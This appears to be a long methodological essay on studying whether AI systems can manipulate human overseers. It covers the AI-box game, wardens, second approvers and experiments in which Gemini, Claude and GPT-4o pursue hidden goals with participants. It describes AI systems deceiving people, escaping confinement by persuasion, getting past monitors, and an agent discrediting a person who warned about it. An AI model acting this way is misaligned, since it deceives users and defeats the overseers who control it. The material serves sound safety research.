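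Zimbardo's defence works only because he states his conclusion broadly. Instructions from a superior are part of a situation, and real guards receive them too. But in the original report, he and his colleagues claimed more narrowly that the uniform and the power were enough to make guards harsh, without an authority pressing them to be. Evidence from the archive undermines most of the support for that claim. The experiment still provides evidence that some ordinary young men will mistreat others in a role-play when the people running it encourage them to, which is closer to Milgram's finding than Zimbardo and his colleagues thought.

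### Guards without a coach

If the Stanford guards were cruel because they were encouraged to be, guards who receive no such encouragement should be less cruel. Lovibond and colleagues ran mock prisons in Australia in 1979 in which they instructed guards to be authoritarian, democratic or participatory. According to Haslam and colleagues, only the authoritarian instructions led to anything like the behaviour at Stanford.

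Reicher and Haslam (2006) divided men at random into guards and prisoners and kept them in a purpose-built institution for eight days while the BBC filmed them. They told the guards not to use violence but gave them no other instructions about how to behave. The guards did not identify with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overcame them. The men then set up an egalitarian system. When it began to fail, some proposed a harsh new regime, and the others resisted it less and less.

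So random assignment to a powerful role does not reliably make people cruel. The lack of coaching may not explain the difference from Stanford, because much else had changed in thirty years. The guards also knew that they would be on television. Expecting their families and employers to watch would have given them a strong reason not to bully anybody, so they may also have been doing what they thought an audience wanted. Lovibond's study is better evidence about the effect of instructions, because the instructions were what differed between its groups.

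### Expectations in a study of manipulative AI

Suppose a woman signs up for a study of "AI and persuasion". The consent form warns her that she may find some messages manipulative. She spends an hour with an AI agent that compliments her and keeps asking her to approve the same file transfer. She will probably work out that the study is about whether she gives in, but she may not know which result the researchers hope for. She may approve the transfer to help them if she thinks they want to show how dangerous AI is, or refuse it so as not to look foolish if she thinks they are testing how alert she is.

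Both reactions can occur in the same study and cancel out. If ten people in a hundred approve only to help the researchers and ten others refuse only to look alert, the approval rate will be the same as if neither group had reacted this way. The researchers would then have the right rate but be wrong about why a fifth of the participants chose as they did. Another study with a slightly different consent form could get a very different rate.

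Gatekeepers in the AI-box game did not have to guess what result Yudkowsky wanted, because he said publicly that he wanted to show people they were wrong to be sure they could refuse to let the AI out. A gatekeeper who shared his worries about AI might have been glad to help him make the point, while one who disliked being told what they would do might have refused for that reason alone. Orne's observation about obvious purposes suggests that such defiance should be common, but the record of the game is too limited to show whether it was.

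A researcher who suspects that participants are yielding to be helpful can start with Orne's check, which is to show the agent's messages to people outside the study and ask them what the study is for and at which message, if any, they would approve. If the outsiders say they would approve about as often as the participants did and at the same point, the participants may have done what the situation seemed to call for without feeling much pressure. If hardly any outsiders expect to approve but 40% of participants do, helpfulness is a less likely explanation. It isn't ruled out, because people dislike predicting that they will be fooled, so the researcher should also ask the outsiders what a typical participant would do.

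She can also borrow the design of the panic-button study. A second group signs the same consent form and reads the same warnings, but their agent asks for approval once, politely, and accepts a refusal, so manipulation cannot explain any approvals in this group. If the group approves nearly as often as the people the agent flatters and nags, most of the approvals in the main study probably have some other cause, such as a wish to be cooperative.

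Resistance needs a different test, because a participant who refuses everything might be good at spotting manipulation or might only be trying to look vigilant. The researcher can mix in plainly harmless requests. Someone who recognises manipulation should still approve these, while someone who thinks the study is about saying no will tend to refuse them too. The researcher can also tell some participants that they are trying out a new approval screen. If this group approves the dangerous transfer more often than participants warned that the study is about persuasion, the warning has lowered the approval rate. But the warning may do this by making people better at recognising manipulation, which would be a real benefit and not an artefact.

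The researcher can separate these effects by giving everyone the same information about manipulation and varying only what she says she expects. Suppose she tells 100 people that most participants give in and another 100 that most hold out, and both groups then deal with the same agent. If 45 approve in the first group and 25 in the second, the stated expectation has shifted the approval rate by 20 percentage points. She should be wary of any finding that depends on a smaller difference, unless she is sure that the groups she compared had the same expectations. If the rates are equal, she can be more confident in her main result, although the participants may not have believed her.

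It also helps to ask participants what they thought the study was about, but the interview is easy to get wrong. Orne described a "pact of ignorance", in which the participant hides what she guessed so that her data will count and the experimenter is happy not to ask further. He advised starting with an open question, pressing people who say they don't know to guess, and using an interviewer who has not seen how they behaved. Even an honest answer can mislead, because a woman who has just approved the transfer may conclude from her own mistake that the study was about gullibility. Her guess would then be a result of her behaviour, not a cause of it. The researcher can avoid this by stopping a separate group just before the decision and asking them then.

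Much of this would be unnecessary if researchers could hide a study's purpose. Anthropic's testers, for example, knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured, which makes it harder to aim at a particular result. But Orne thought that people who know an experiment has a purpose will always form some idea of what it is. If the researcher gives few clues, participants will guess different things. Their guesses are then less likely to push the average in one direction, but they may make the results harder to interpret.

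## When the rules decide the result

Even participants who don't know what a study is about have to follow its rules, and sometimes those rules determine the result. A result is a foregone conclusion if the rules would produce or prevent it whether or not the researcher's hypothesis is true. Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent can manipulate its staff into approving a dangerous file transfer.

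The company's rules may allow only one result. If the agent asks again after every refusal, and the session ends only when the employee approves, everyone who finishes the study will have approved, regardless of how persuasive the agent was.

Rules can also permit both results but make one much easier. Approving might take one click, while refusing might require a 300-word report. Many people would approve just to avoid the report, and the company might wrongly conclude that the AI had manipulated them.

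Finally, even when the rules leave the result open, the researchers may have already decided that AI agents can manipulate people. They take the employee's approval as confirmation, but if she refuses, they conclude that this agent was too weak and that a better one would have succeeded.

### How much a result can show

The likelihood ratio measures how well a result distinguishes between a hypothesis being true and being false. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds.

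The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher asks people to guard a confined AI, and she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that people are vulnerable to manipulation. Participants who refuse to release the AI must write a long report, so a participant releases it with probability 0.9 if people are vulnerable and 0.8 if they are not. The likelihood ratio of a release is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If a participant releases the AI, her odds that people are vulnerable go from 1:1 to 1.125:1, a probability of about 53%, so she has learned almost nothing.

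Now suppose that releasing and refusing take one click each, and that the probability of release is 0.5 for vulnerable people and 0.05 for others. A release has a ratio of 10 and raises her belief from 50% to 91%. A refusal has a ratio of 0.5/0.95 and lowers her belief from 50% to about 34%. The refusal changes her belief less because even vulnerable people refuse half the time in this example.

Even with more participants, the study with the long report would need a control group that guards the AI under the same rules but without any manipulation. Otherwise, if 85 out of 100 people release the AI, the researcher cannot know how many would have done so without being vulnerable to manipulation.

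A Bayesian is someone who revises their beliefs by this arithmetic. *When several bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning* (1996) sets out conditions under which a Bayesian cannot design an experiment that is certain to make a hypothesis less probable. The one-click study illustrates why. Before it starts, the researcher expects a release with probability 27.5%, which would move her belief to 91%, and a refusal with probability 72.5%, which would move it to 34%. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 50%, which is what she believed already. If she is sure beforehand that the study will strengthen her case, she will misread at least one of the possible results.

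### Rules that help the AI player

Most of the AI-box game's rules were written after the first two games, in which both gatekeepers released the AI. Yudkowsky explains that he and those gatekeepers had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum, although he voluntarily kept to the limits he later set for the AI player. He wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules sooner. Those rules therefore cannot explain the first two releases, but they have shaped the games that other people play.

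The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, and cannot arrange to destroy the AI if it argues for its freedom. This helps the AI player by removing a real overseer's simplest safeguard, closing the window and telling somebody. Yudkowsky's version lets the gatekeeper type "k" after every message or look at Facebook during the game, but Tuxedage banned both as contrary to the spirit of the game. He also reminded AI players that they need not reply to the gatekeeper, who must reply to them. Some rule of this kind makes sense, because nobody would build an AI and then ignore everything it wrote. But a real overseer could read its answers and still walk away when it began to plead.

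One gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI and may not consult friends or make it face a committee. This also helps the AI player, who has to persuade only one person. But the rule leaves out the danger that someone without authority could release the AI. Yudkowsky mentions that if security were lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone.

If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and carry on. The gatekeeper loses the chance to calm down, sleep and notice the flaw in an argument. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015), who had won a game as the AI, told the losing gatekeeper that he would do well in real life, where he would have time to step away, breathe and consult other people.

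The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one, and the gatekeeper may not claim that it killed the patients. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI player decides what he sees. This removes independent testing, perhaps the most important safeguard. The gatekeeper's only protection is that he can refuse to release the AI whatever the tests show.

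Control over the story can matter even before the conversation starts. In pinkgothic's game, the players agreed that the gatekeeper was the head of the project, that his staff were competent, and that he trusted their judgement completely. A colleague who reviewed the game thought this backstory might have encouraged him to trust the AI's design, though probably not enough to change the outcome. She and pinkgothic concluded that the rules should provide a neutral setting.

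### Rules that help the gatekeeper

The AI player may promise anything within the story, but may not bribe or threaten the person playing the gatekeeper. An AI agent with internet access might do both, so the rule excludes a real danger from the experiment.

Tricking the gatekeeper does not count as a release either. He could accept a blueprint for a machine he doesn't understand, or let the AI send requests over the internet, and still win as long as he never knowingly released it. In one game the AI player lost, the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and allowed nanobots it had designed into the atmosphere. A real AI with those concessions might no longer have needed the gatekeeper. Because of this rule, the result doesn't reflect mistaken approvals, which may well be more common than knowing release among people who approve requests all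 day.

The gatekeeper can refuse without giving reasons, can drop out of character, and has the final say in any dispute about the rules. A real overseer may have to explain to a manager why she is holding up a job, and the manager may overrule her. She also cannot escape an upsetting conversation by reminding herself that it is only a game.

A gatekeeper who has this freedom may not use it. Before pinkgothic's game, the gatekeeper gave the AI zero chance of getting out, because he meant to keep it in by any means. The AI pleaded that confinement was torture and that the gatekeeper might already have erased its memory and restarted it many times. In pinkgothic's view, the gatekeeper was by then too invested in his part to step out of it easily.

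The same game shows how much can depend on a small rule. The players had agreed that the AI would lose if it had not been released after two and a half hours. The gatekeeper released it after two hours and 32 minutes, and later said he had not thought to check the clock. Checking it would have won him the game, even if he were no better at resisting the argument. The reviewer still counted the game as a win for the AI, and Yudkowsky's rules allow a game to continue for as long as the gatekeeper keeps talking.

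Secrecy helps both players, but it probably helps the AI player more, because they can say cruel or shameful things without anyone else finding out. In a company, a log that colleagues could read might be a safeguard, because one of them could notice the manipulation in time to stop it.

### Can the gatekeeper lose, and can the AI lose?

People have made opposite complaints about these rules. One is that a gatekeeper cannot lose unless he wants to, since he can answer every message with "no" and collect his money. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes a reader who could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously "when there's $10 to be had". Tuxedage, who had won as the AI, agreed that gatekeepers should win by default and called exceptions a statistical anomaly.

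The opposite complaint is that Yudkowsky designed the game to favour the AI. One person must talk with a manipulator for two hours, without the colleagues, delays and tests that a sensible organisation would use, and the manipulator decides what is true in the game.

Both complaints are partly right. The rules permit either result, and both have occurred. However, the rules make refusal so easy that a gatekeeper who cares only about winning will almost certainly refuse, so his refusal is weak evidence that he could resist a real AI. His release of the AI would be much more informative, because he would have given up an easy win. But gatekeepers often wanted other things as well, such as an interesting evening, which makes their releases less informative. The second complaint matters when somebody uses a release to predict what would happen in an organisation that had kept its safeguards.

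People can also decide the conclusion in advance by how they interpret the results. Someone who believes that a transhuman AI would get out can say after every refusal that the person playing the AI wasn't persuasive enough. This is logically sound, since the belief concerns a much stronger persuader, but it means that no number of refusals could count against the belief. Sceptics can explain away releases in the same way. For example, the reader who was baffled that anyone would give up $10 thought that Yudkowsky might have faked the tests.

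Readers may still disagree about what a game shows after the players publish the conversation. pinkgothic and the gatekeeper released their log, although they had to reconstruct part of it from memory. One reader said they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they had been worried about the AI, but still found the log very convincing evidence that somebody would let a real AI out. Another accepted that the game had happened as described but still did not believe the result.

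### A defence for one narrow claim

Yudkowsky's defence is that he wrote the rules to test one very strong claim, that no words could ever persuade a person who has resolved to refuse. Someone who makes this claim is relying entirely on his own will, not on a committee, a week's delay or an independent laboratory, so he cannot fairly complain when the game leaves those out. He has also said that nothing the AI tells him will make a difference, so it is fair to make him listen. The ban on bribes helps him, because his claim was only about words.

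The defence is weaker for the rule about test results, which turns the AI player's words into facts in the story. If he announces that every test has shown the AI to be safe, a gatekeeper who then releases it may only be following the evidence he has, without having been manipulated. A careful gatekeeper would ignore the tests because the AI is supposed to be clever enough to fake them. But then he has no way to find out whether it is safe, while a real overseer might have one.

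The claim is also about people who have made up their minds, and the rules do not ensure that the gatekeeper has. Even if the claim is true, a gatekeeper might release the AI out of boredom, to help Yudkowsky make his point, or for some other reason. In another invented example, 30% of games would end in release if the claim were false and 2% if it were true. A release would then be 15 times as likely if the claim were false, and someone who started at even odds should be 94% sure that it is false. If other reasons raised the 2% to 20%, a release would be only 1.5 times as likely if the claim were false, and the same person should be only 60% sure. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders have trouble judging which case is closer to the truth.

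The game can refute the narrow claim if the gatekeeper was really determined to refuse. It cannot support a claim about an organisation in which two people must approve a release, wait a day and have an outside laboratory test the AI. The rules removed all three safeguards, so a release in the game is no evidence that they would fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI wins over a single overseer in 30% of attempts, and that each safeguard independently stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. Then about one attempt in 400 succeeds. If whatever persuaded the overseer also gets the AI past the safeguards, the figure stays close to 30%, but the result of the game would be the same in both cases.

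A refusal in the game does not show that the organisation is safe, because the rules exclude bribery, trickery and attempts to persuade other people in the building, such as a night janitor.

### Adding a second person

Yudkowsky suggested variants that would restore some of this, though he did not have time to run them. In one, the AI player has to persuade all or most of a committee. In another, a single gatekeeper plays the whole committee, which would mostly show what he imagines his colleagues would say. In a third, the gatekeeper is physically able to release the AI but has no right to. In a fourth, the AI can win by trickery, and an outside judge reads the chat to decide whether it has.

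In the variant most like an office, any one of several gatekeepers can release the AI, but they are allowed to do so only if they all agree. The AI can talk to any of them in secret, and each can tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie. Adding gatekeepers could make this less safe, because the AI needs only one who is willing to break the rule. If release required a separate key from each gatekeeper, the AI would have to persuade them all.

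How much it helps to require a second approver depends on whether the two fail independently. An AI with a 30% chance of persuading each person has a 9% chance of persuading both if their decisions are independent, but a 30% chance if the same argument works on both or neither. The AI could also recruit the first person to help persuade the second.

Research on double-checking gives reasons for caution. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, people working in pairs cross-checked the automation less often than people working alone, and in one study a pair's combined checks were no more extensive than one person's. Psychologists call this social loafing, where people put less effort into a shared task,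 particularly if nobody can tell who did what.

Cymek then ran two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, Cymek found no sign of loafing, and the pairs found more targets but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, they spent less time searching, though the pair still found more targets than a person working alone. This suggests that a second approver should decide before seeing the first one's decision. But nobody was trying to mislead the inspectors, so we can learn about missed warnings from these experiments but very little about resistance to persuasion.

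A second opinion can also make people reject good advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked crowd workers to judge whether film reviews were positive, with an AI system's recommendation on screen. In two randomised experiments with 428 and 516 people, those who always saw a second opinion followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. They were not significantly more accurate overall in the first experiment. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI model.

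In a third experiment, 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong recommendations, and in some conditions they did not reject more of the correct ones. Because these people chose to ask, they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways, which makes this result less certain than the other two.

### A second adviser against a manipulator

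*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) included a manipulative AI. In the study, 120 paid participants each made four decisions with an AI system's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent use, which strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the participant's whole home folder. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block anything.

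The manipulative AI got its way 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The drop was 39 percentage points for file access and 45 for investment, but only 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often. They were therefore somewhat more cautious in general, but general caution alone would probably have lowered the success rates of the honest and manipulative AIs by more similar amounts.

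Wachowiak and colleagues do not know whether people responded to the warden's advice, to getting alerts regardless of what they said, or just to having a warden. Participants who have a warden can also easily guess that the study is about manipulation. The researchers could separate these explanations by giving another group a warden that sends equally frequent but uninformative warnings. Simulations with other language models in place of the participants suggest that the content of the advice matters, but the researchers also found that no single model predicted people's behavior well.

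One of the study's rules favoured the warden by keeping its messages private, so the manipulative AI could not read or answer them. In the July 2026 incident, an AI agent responded to a public warning by trying to discredit the person who gave it. A manipulator that knows about the warden might start by telling the user to ignore it, so 30.4% could be too low for a more realistic contest. But the researchers also built the warden from a weaker model than the manipulator, and a stronger one might have worked better.

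A second AI can also help people detect deception by contradicting the first. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which a person questions two AI agents, one of which has been instructed to deceive, and tries to identify the deceptive one. The player knows that exactly one agent is deceptive and would be right half the time by guessing, whereas an overseer at work does not know whether she is being deceived at all. The game can therefore show how well people compare two accounts when they have been told that one source is deceptive, but not whether they would become suspicious without being told.

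### How to check a design

The most direct check is to change a rule and see whether the result changes. Economists learned this from the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Many people give something. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) varied the choices open to nearly 200 "dictators" and let some of them take money from the stranger as well. Far fewer of those who could take money gave anything. In later experiments, the same change cut the share of givers from about 75% to about 35%. Nobody had to take money, so people who gave simply out of generosity should still have given. When people can't take money, giving nothing is the meanest choice they have, and this seems to have prompted some of the gifts.

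A researcher studying approvals could likewise add a third button to a screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse". In the warden study, some participants who hesitated to give an honest agent access to a folder offered to upload particular files instead. With only two buttons, the researchers would have had to misclassify these participants as either trusting or obstructive.

Experiments should also let some participants leave. A randomly chosen group of gatekeepers could end the conversation at any time and still be paid, while the rest played under the usual rules. Those who left would count as having kept the AI in. If 30% released the AI when they had to stay and 5% did when they could leave, most of the releases under the usual rules would have depended on the rule against leaving. The 30% figure might still apply to an employee whose job requires her to keep reading, but it would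 be wrong for one who can log off.

Before running the study, the researcher can show its rules to outsiders and ask them to predict how many participants would approve if the manipulation had no effect, and how many would if it worked. These predictions give a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio, whereas Orne's check tests whether outsiders can guess what the participants did. If the outsiders answer 80% and 90%, the researcher should change the rules before spending money on participants. Outsiders predict badly, as they did for Milgram, so a small pilot with a control group would be better if the researcher can afford it.

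She should also write down beforehand which results would count against her hypothesis. Wachowiak and colleagues registered the prediction that the warden would lower the manipulator's success in every scenario, so readers can see that the hiring result fell short of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly calls for control conditions, clearer theories and less reliance on anecdotes in research on whether AI systems scheme. It compares that research with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language.

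For the AI-box game, this would mean replacing the claim about transhuman AI with one that a human player could fail to support. The person playing the AI might predict, for example, that he can persuade at least one in five gatekeepers with a large sum at stake. If he were right, he would lose ten such games in a row at most about 11% of the time, and twenty in a row at most about 1% of the time. He could agree in advance to withdraw the claim after twenty straight defeats.

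## Experiments in which participants have something to lose

A gatekeeper in the AI-box game usually had little money at stake, and the "AI" was another person typing. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 used a real language model as the persuader, and some also gave participants money that they could lose. If researchers pay a participant for correct answers, she earns less when the AI misleads her, so she has a reason to resist it. If they instead ask her after the conversation to give up part of her pay, they learn how far she will act on what the AI told her, but she had no financial reason to resist it during the conversation.

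### Invented charities, funds and supplements

The largest of these experiments took the second approach. In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported nine studies of the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each country they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they judged a real proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, for example a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slow-acting one that did not. About a third of the participants, chosen at random,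 then read six information cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Afterwards, everyone gave an opinion again.

The researchers always gave Gemini the hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. For half of the people who talked to it, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

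Participants in the policy studies wrongly thought that local civic groups were partners in the research. After giving their final opinion, they could offer to sign a petition, and could then donate any part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a fictitious campaign group. Those in the finance studies wrongly thought they were trying out an investment platform. In the British and American versions, they received an extra pound or dollar, which they could keep or invest in the mix of funds they had just chosen. The researchers told them that the investment might double, stay the same or halve. Those in the health studies could give up some or all of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred. At the end, the researchers explained the deception in a video and a text, and set a quiz to make sure that participants had understood.

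Nobody could lose more than a few dollars, and giving up money was not always a mistake. Someone who has come to oppose facial recognition may be glad to fund a campaign against it. Risking a dollar to end up with either two dollars or fifty cents is a good bet if the outcomes are about equally likely, and half of the people who had only read cards took it. The payments show that participants were willing to act on their opinions, but not that the AI had harmed them.

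### What the conversations changed

The table shows how many people in each group did each thing, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts. The figures for changing sides cover only people who began on the side that the cards or the AI argued against.

| Outcome | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
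| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

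Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where people who talked to it were much more likely to change funds and somewhat more likely to invest their own bonus. In the policy studies, it changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition. In health, the version given only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and it was worse at strengthening existing preferences (50% against 58%). The version told to manipulate persuaded more people to switch supplements but had no detectable effect on what they paid.

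The policy studies provide only weak evidence that talking to Gemini made people more likely to sign petitions but not to donate. It multiplied the odds of donating by about 1.25, nearly the same as the 1.25 to 1.34 for signing. The effect on donations was not statistically significant, but far fewer people donated than signed, so that estimate is less precise. The data are compatible with anything from no effect on donations to about five extra donors in every hundred people.

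The manipulative version of Gemini changed more minds in health (55%) than in policy (49%), so the small effects in health don't necessarily mean that people are harder to manipulate about their bodies than about politics. The cards were also more persuasive in health, which made Gemini's advantage over them smaller. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards carried reviews from supposed focus groups, which participants may have found more convincing than summaries of search results. They also suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stiff on medical topics, since participants in the health studies rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive.

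The cards are also an imperfect comparison because people can ask an AI questions, and it can address their particular doubts. The researchers acknowledge that part of Gemini's advantage in finance may have come from this rather than from manipulation. To isolate the effect of manipulation, they would have needed a third AI group in which Gemini simply helped people decide.

The comparisons between countries have a similar problem. People in India differed from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to commit money in the policy and health studies, although their existing opinions strengthened less often. But the researchers combined the experimental groups before comparing countries, so these differences may have appeared whether or not an AI was trying to manipulate the participants.

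### More manipulation, but few more changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check Gemini's messages from the policy studies for eight manipulative cues. It flagged 30.3% of messages when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate people, and 8.8% when they had only given it a hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attempts to blame or disparage some group.

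One AI group received more than three times as many manipulative messages as the other, with little visible effect on the outcome. In the policy studies, 49% of people changed sides in one group and 46% in the other, and almost exactly the same share donated. Across the three subjects, the two AI groups differed significantly on only three of twelve outcomes: the strengthening of existing preferences in finance and the two measures of opinion in health.

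This result does not rule out that manipulation helps. For changes of side in the policy studies, the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about two percentage points in favour of the milder instructions to about ten in favour of manipulation. A five-point difference could matter to an overseer who makes hundreds of decisions. But the result suggests that much of Gemini's influence came from something both versions did, such as presenting a great deal of one-sided information. Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about why AI systems out-argued expert humans.

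The counts of manipulative messages are uncertain. The judging model classified 95% of clear examples correctly, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. In another small test on difficult examples, experts' labels matched the model's only slightly, and experts agreed with lay raters no more often than chance would predict. If informed people cannot agree on which messages are manipulative, a rate of 30.3% depends heavily on who judges the messages.

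People changed their opinions less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Gemini chose when to use each cue, so these correlations do not show what effect the cues had. It may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already refusing to change their minds, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

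### What participants could not check

An employee who doubts an AI agent's story about a customer can call the customer. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants in the policy studies leave the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the charities were not real. The funds and supplements were also invented, so even someone free to search would have found no customer reviews, regulator's warnings or price history.

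That left participants with the descriptions the researchers gave them, the words of the AI or the cards, and their own general knowledge, which was more useful in some studies than in others. Many people have a settled view about facial recognition or the minimum wage, but nobody could have had one about an imaginary supplement. If people changed their minds more readily about funds than about policies, this may be partly because they knew less about the funds.

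The ban on searching resembles the rule in the AI-box game that lets the AI player supply the results of every test. It removes a safeguard, so the measured rates may be too high for people who would normally check, though they may be about right for people who never do. The experiment does not show how common it is never to check. The researchers could find out by letting a randomly chosen half of the participants search during the conversation. They would then have to use real charities or build websites for the false ones, because a charity with no trace on the internet would reveal the deception.

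### Paid to be right

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports the quiz experiment that Clark described in *Import AI 414*. Participants had a direct reason to resist being misled, because they earned money for right answers. Each answered ten questions with two possible answers. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful. Anyone who searched the web would be excluded.

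People working alone were wrong 30% of the time. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people gave it about 45% of the time, so Claude added about 15 percentage points to the error rate. Paid human persuaders added about 8. When Claude argued for the right answer, it raised accuracy from 70% to 82%.

So an AI can mislead people who would earn more by ignoring it, at least on quiz questions. This makes the study better evidence about motivated people than most of the AI-box games. However, its participants were motivated to be right, which is different from being determined to refuse. A quiz taker who is unsure of an answer does well to consider advice from any source, because he has to work out which answer is correct. A gatekeeper can protect himself just by saying no.

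The study also does not show how much the money mattered, because everyone who took the quiz had an incentive to be accurate. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to vary the stakes at random, for example by paying half the participants ten cents per correct answer and the other half ten dollars. If Claude misled both groups equally often, lack of effort was probably not the reason people gave in. None of the experiments in this section made this comparison.

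Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead with each question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently stuck to a correct answer against Claude's advice, they followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They seem to have trusted it less after catching an error, although the difference could also arise because people who know more catch more errors and need less advice.

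### Choices made on someone else's behalf

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make hypothetical choices. Each participant played a user with an assigned problem, such as wanting a fitness tracker on a limited budget or having fallen out with a close friend. Participants rated four options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One option suited the user, and the other three would harm the user in some way, for example by tying them to a subscription they couldn't afford. Participants' choices didn't affect their pay. They earned about £8, and the best tenth received a small bonus for the quality of their conversations and for finishing on time.

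The study's comparison group is better than a set of cards. Some participants talked to a neutral version of GPT-4o, instructed to help the user. Others talked to a version with the hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third group talked to a version that had the same goal and a list of psychological techniques. In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. The figure for the neutral version is 28% in the paper's results section but 36% in its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42% for both manipulative versions and 13% for the neutral one.

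All three groups talked to the same model for about the same time, so the hidden goal is the most likely cause of these large differences. That supports a comparison between the groups, but the rates themselves are harder to apply to real purchases. A participant who will never own the fitness tracker has no reason to read the small print, and may accept the AI's suggestion just to get on with the task. The researchers also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful move, so not everyone in the 60% had given up a good choice. And they gave GPT-4o the results of each participant's personality test, which an AI system in a shop would have to guess.

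As in DeepMind's policy studies, instructions to use particular techniques added little. But Sabour and colleagues told even the simpler manipulative version to consider the weaknesses that went with each user's personality, and awarded it imaginary points for steering people towards harm. Their result suggests that GPT-4o did not need a list of techniques once it had these instructions.

### Advisers who are often wrong

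A single conversation cannot show whether people learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments in which people took advice from the same source five times. The participants were psychology students in the first three experiments and online workers, who earned a flat $11, in the fourth. None of the experiments paid people for being right.

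The researchers asked each participant 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had her discuss five of her answers with "an advisor". They did not tell her that the advisor would argue for a position assigned in advance, though the consent form said the study involved some deception and the instructions warned that the advisor might be wrong. The advisor built up a good or bad record in the first four conversations, and the fifth showed how much that record affected her.

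The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the AI. In the last conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that students had given with an average confidence of 95%. Half of the students had been told the correct answer after each of the four earlier conversations. Among these, an AI that had always been right talked 67% out of their correct answer, and one that had always been wrong talked 21% out of it. Among students who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable AI and 48% for the unreliable one. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so students without feedback did not become measurably more careful with an AI that had always been wrong.

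This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that people grew warier of Claude during the quiz. The questions may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could answer 70% of the questions correctly on their own, so they often knew enough to notice Claude's mistakes. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people got right only about half the time, and made sure that half of the answers discussed were wrong. A student who is confidently wrong will mistake a correct adviser for a bad one, and without feedback, her impression of its record will partly reflect her own errors.

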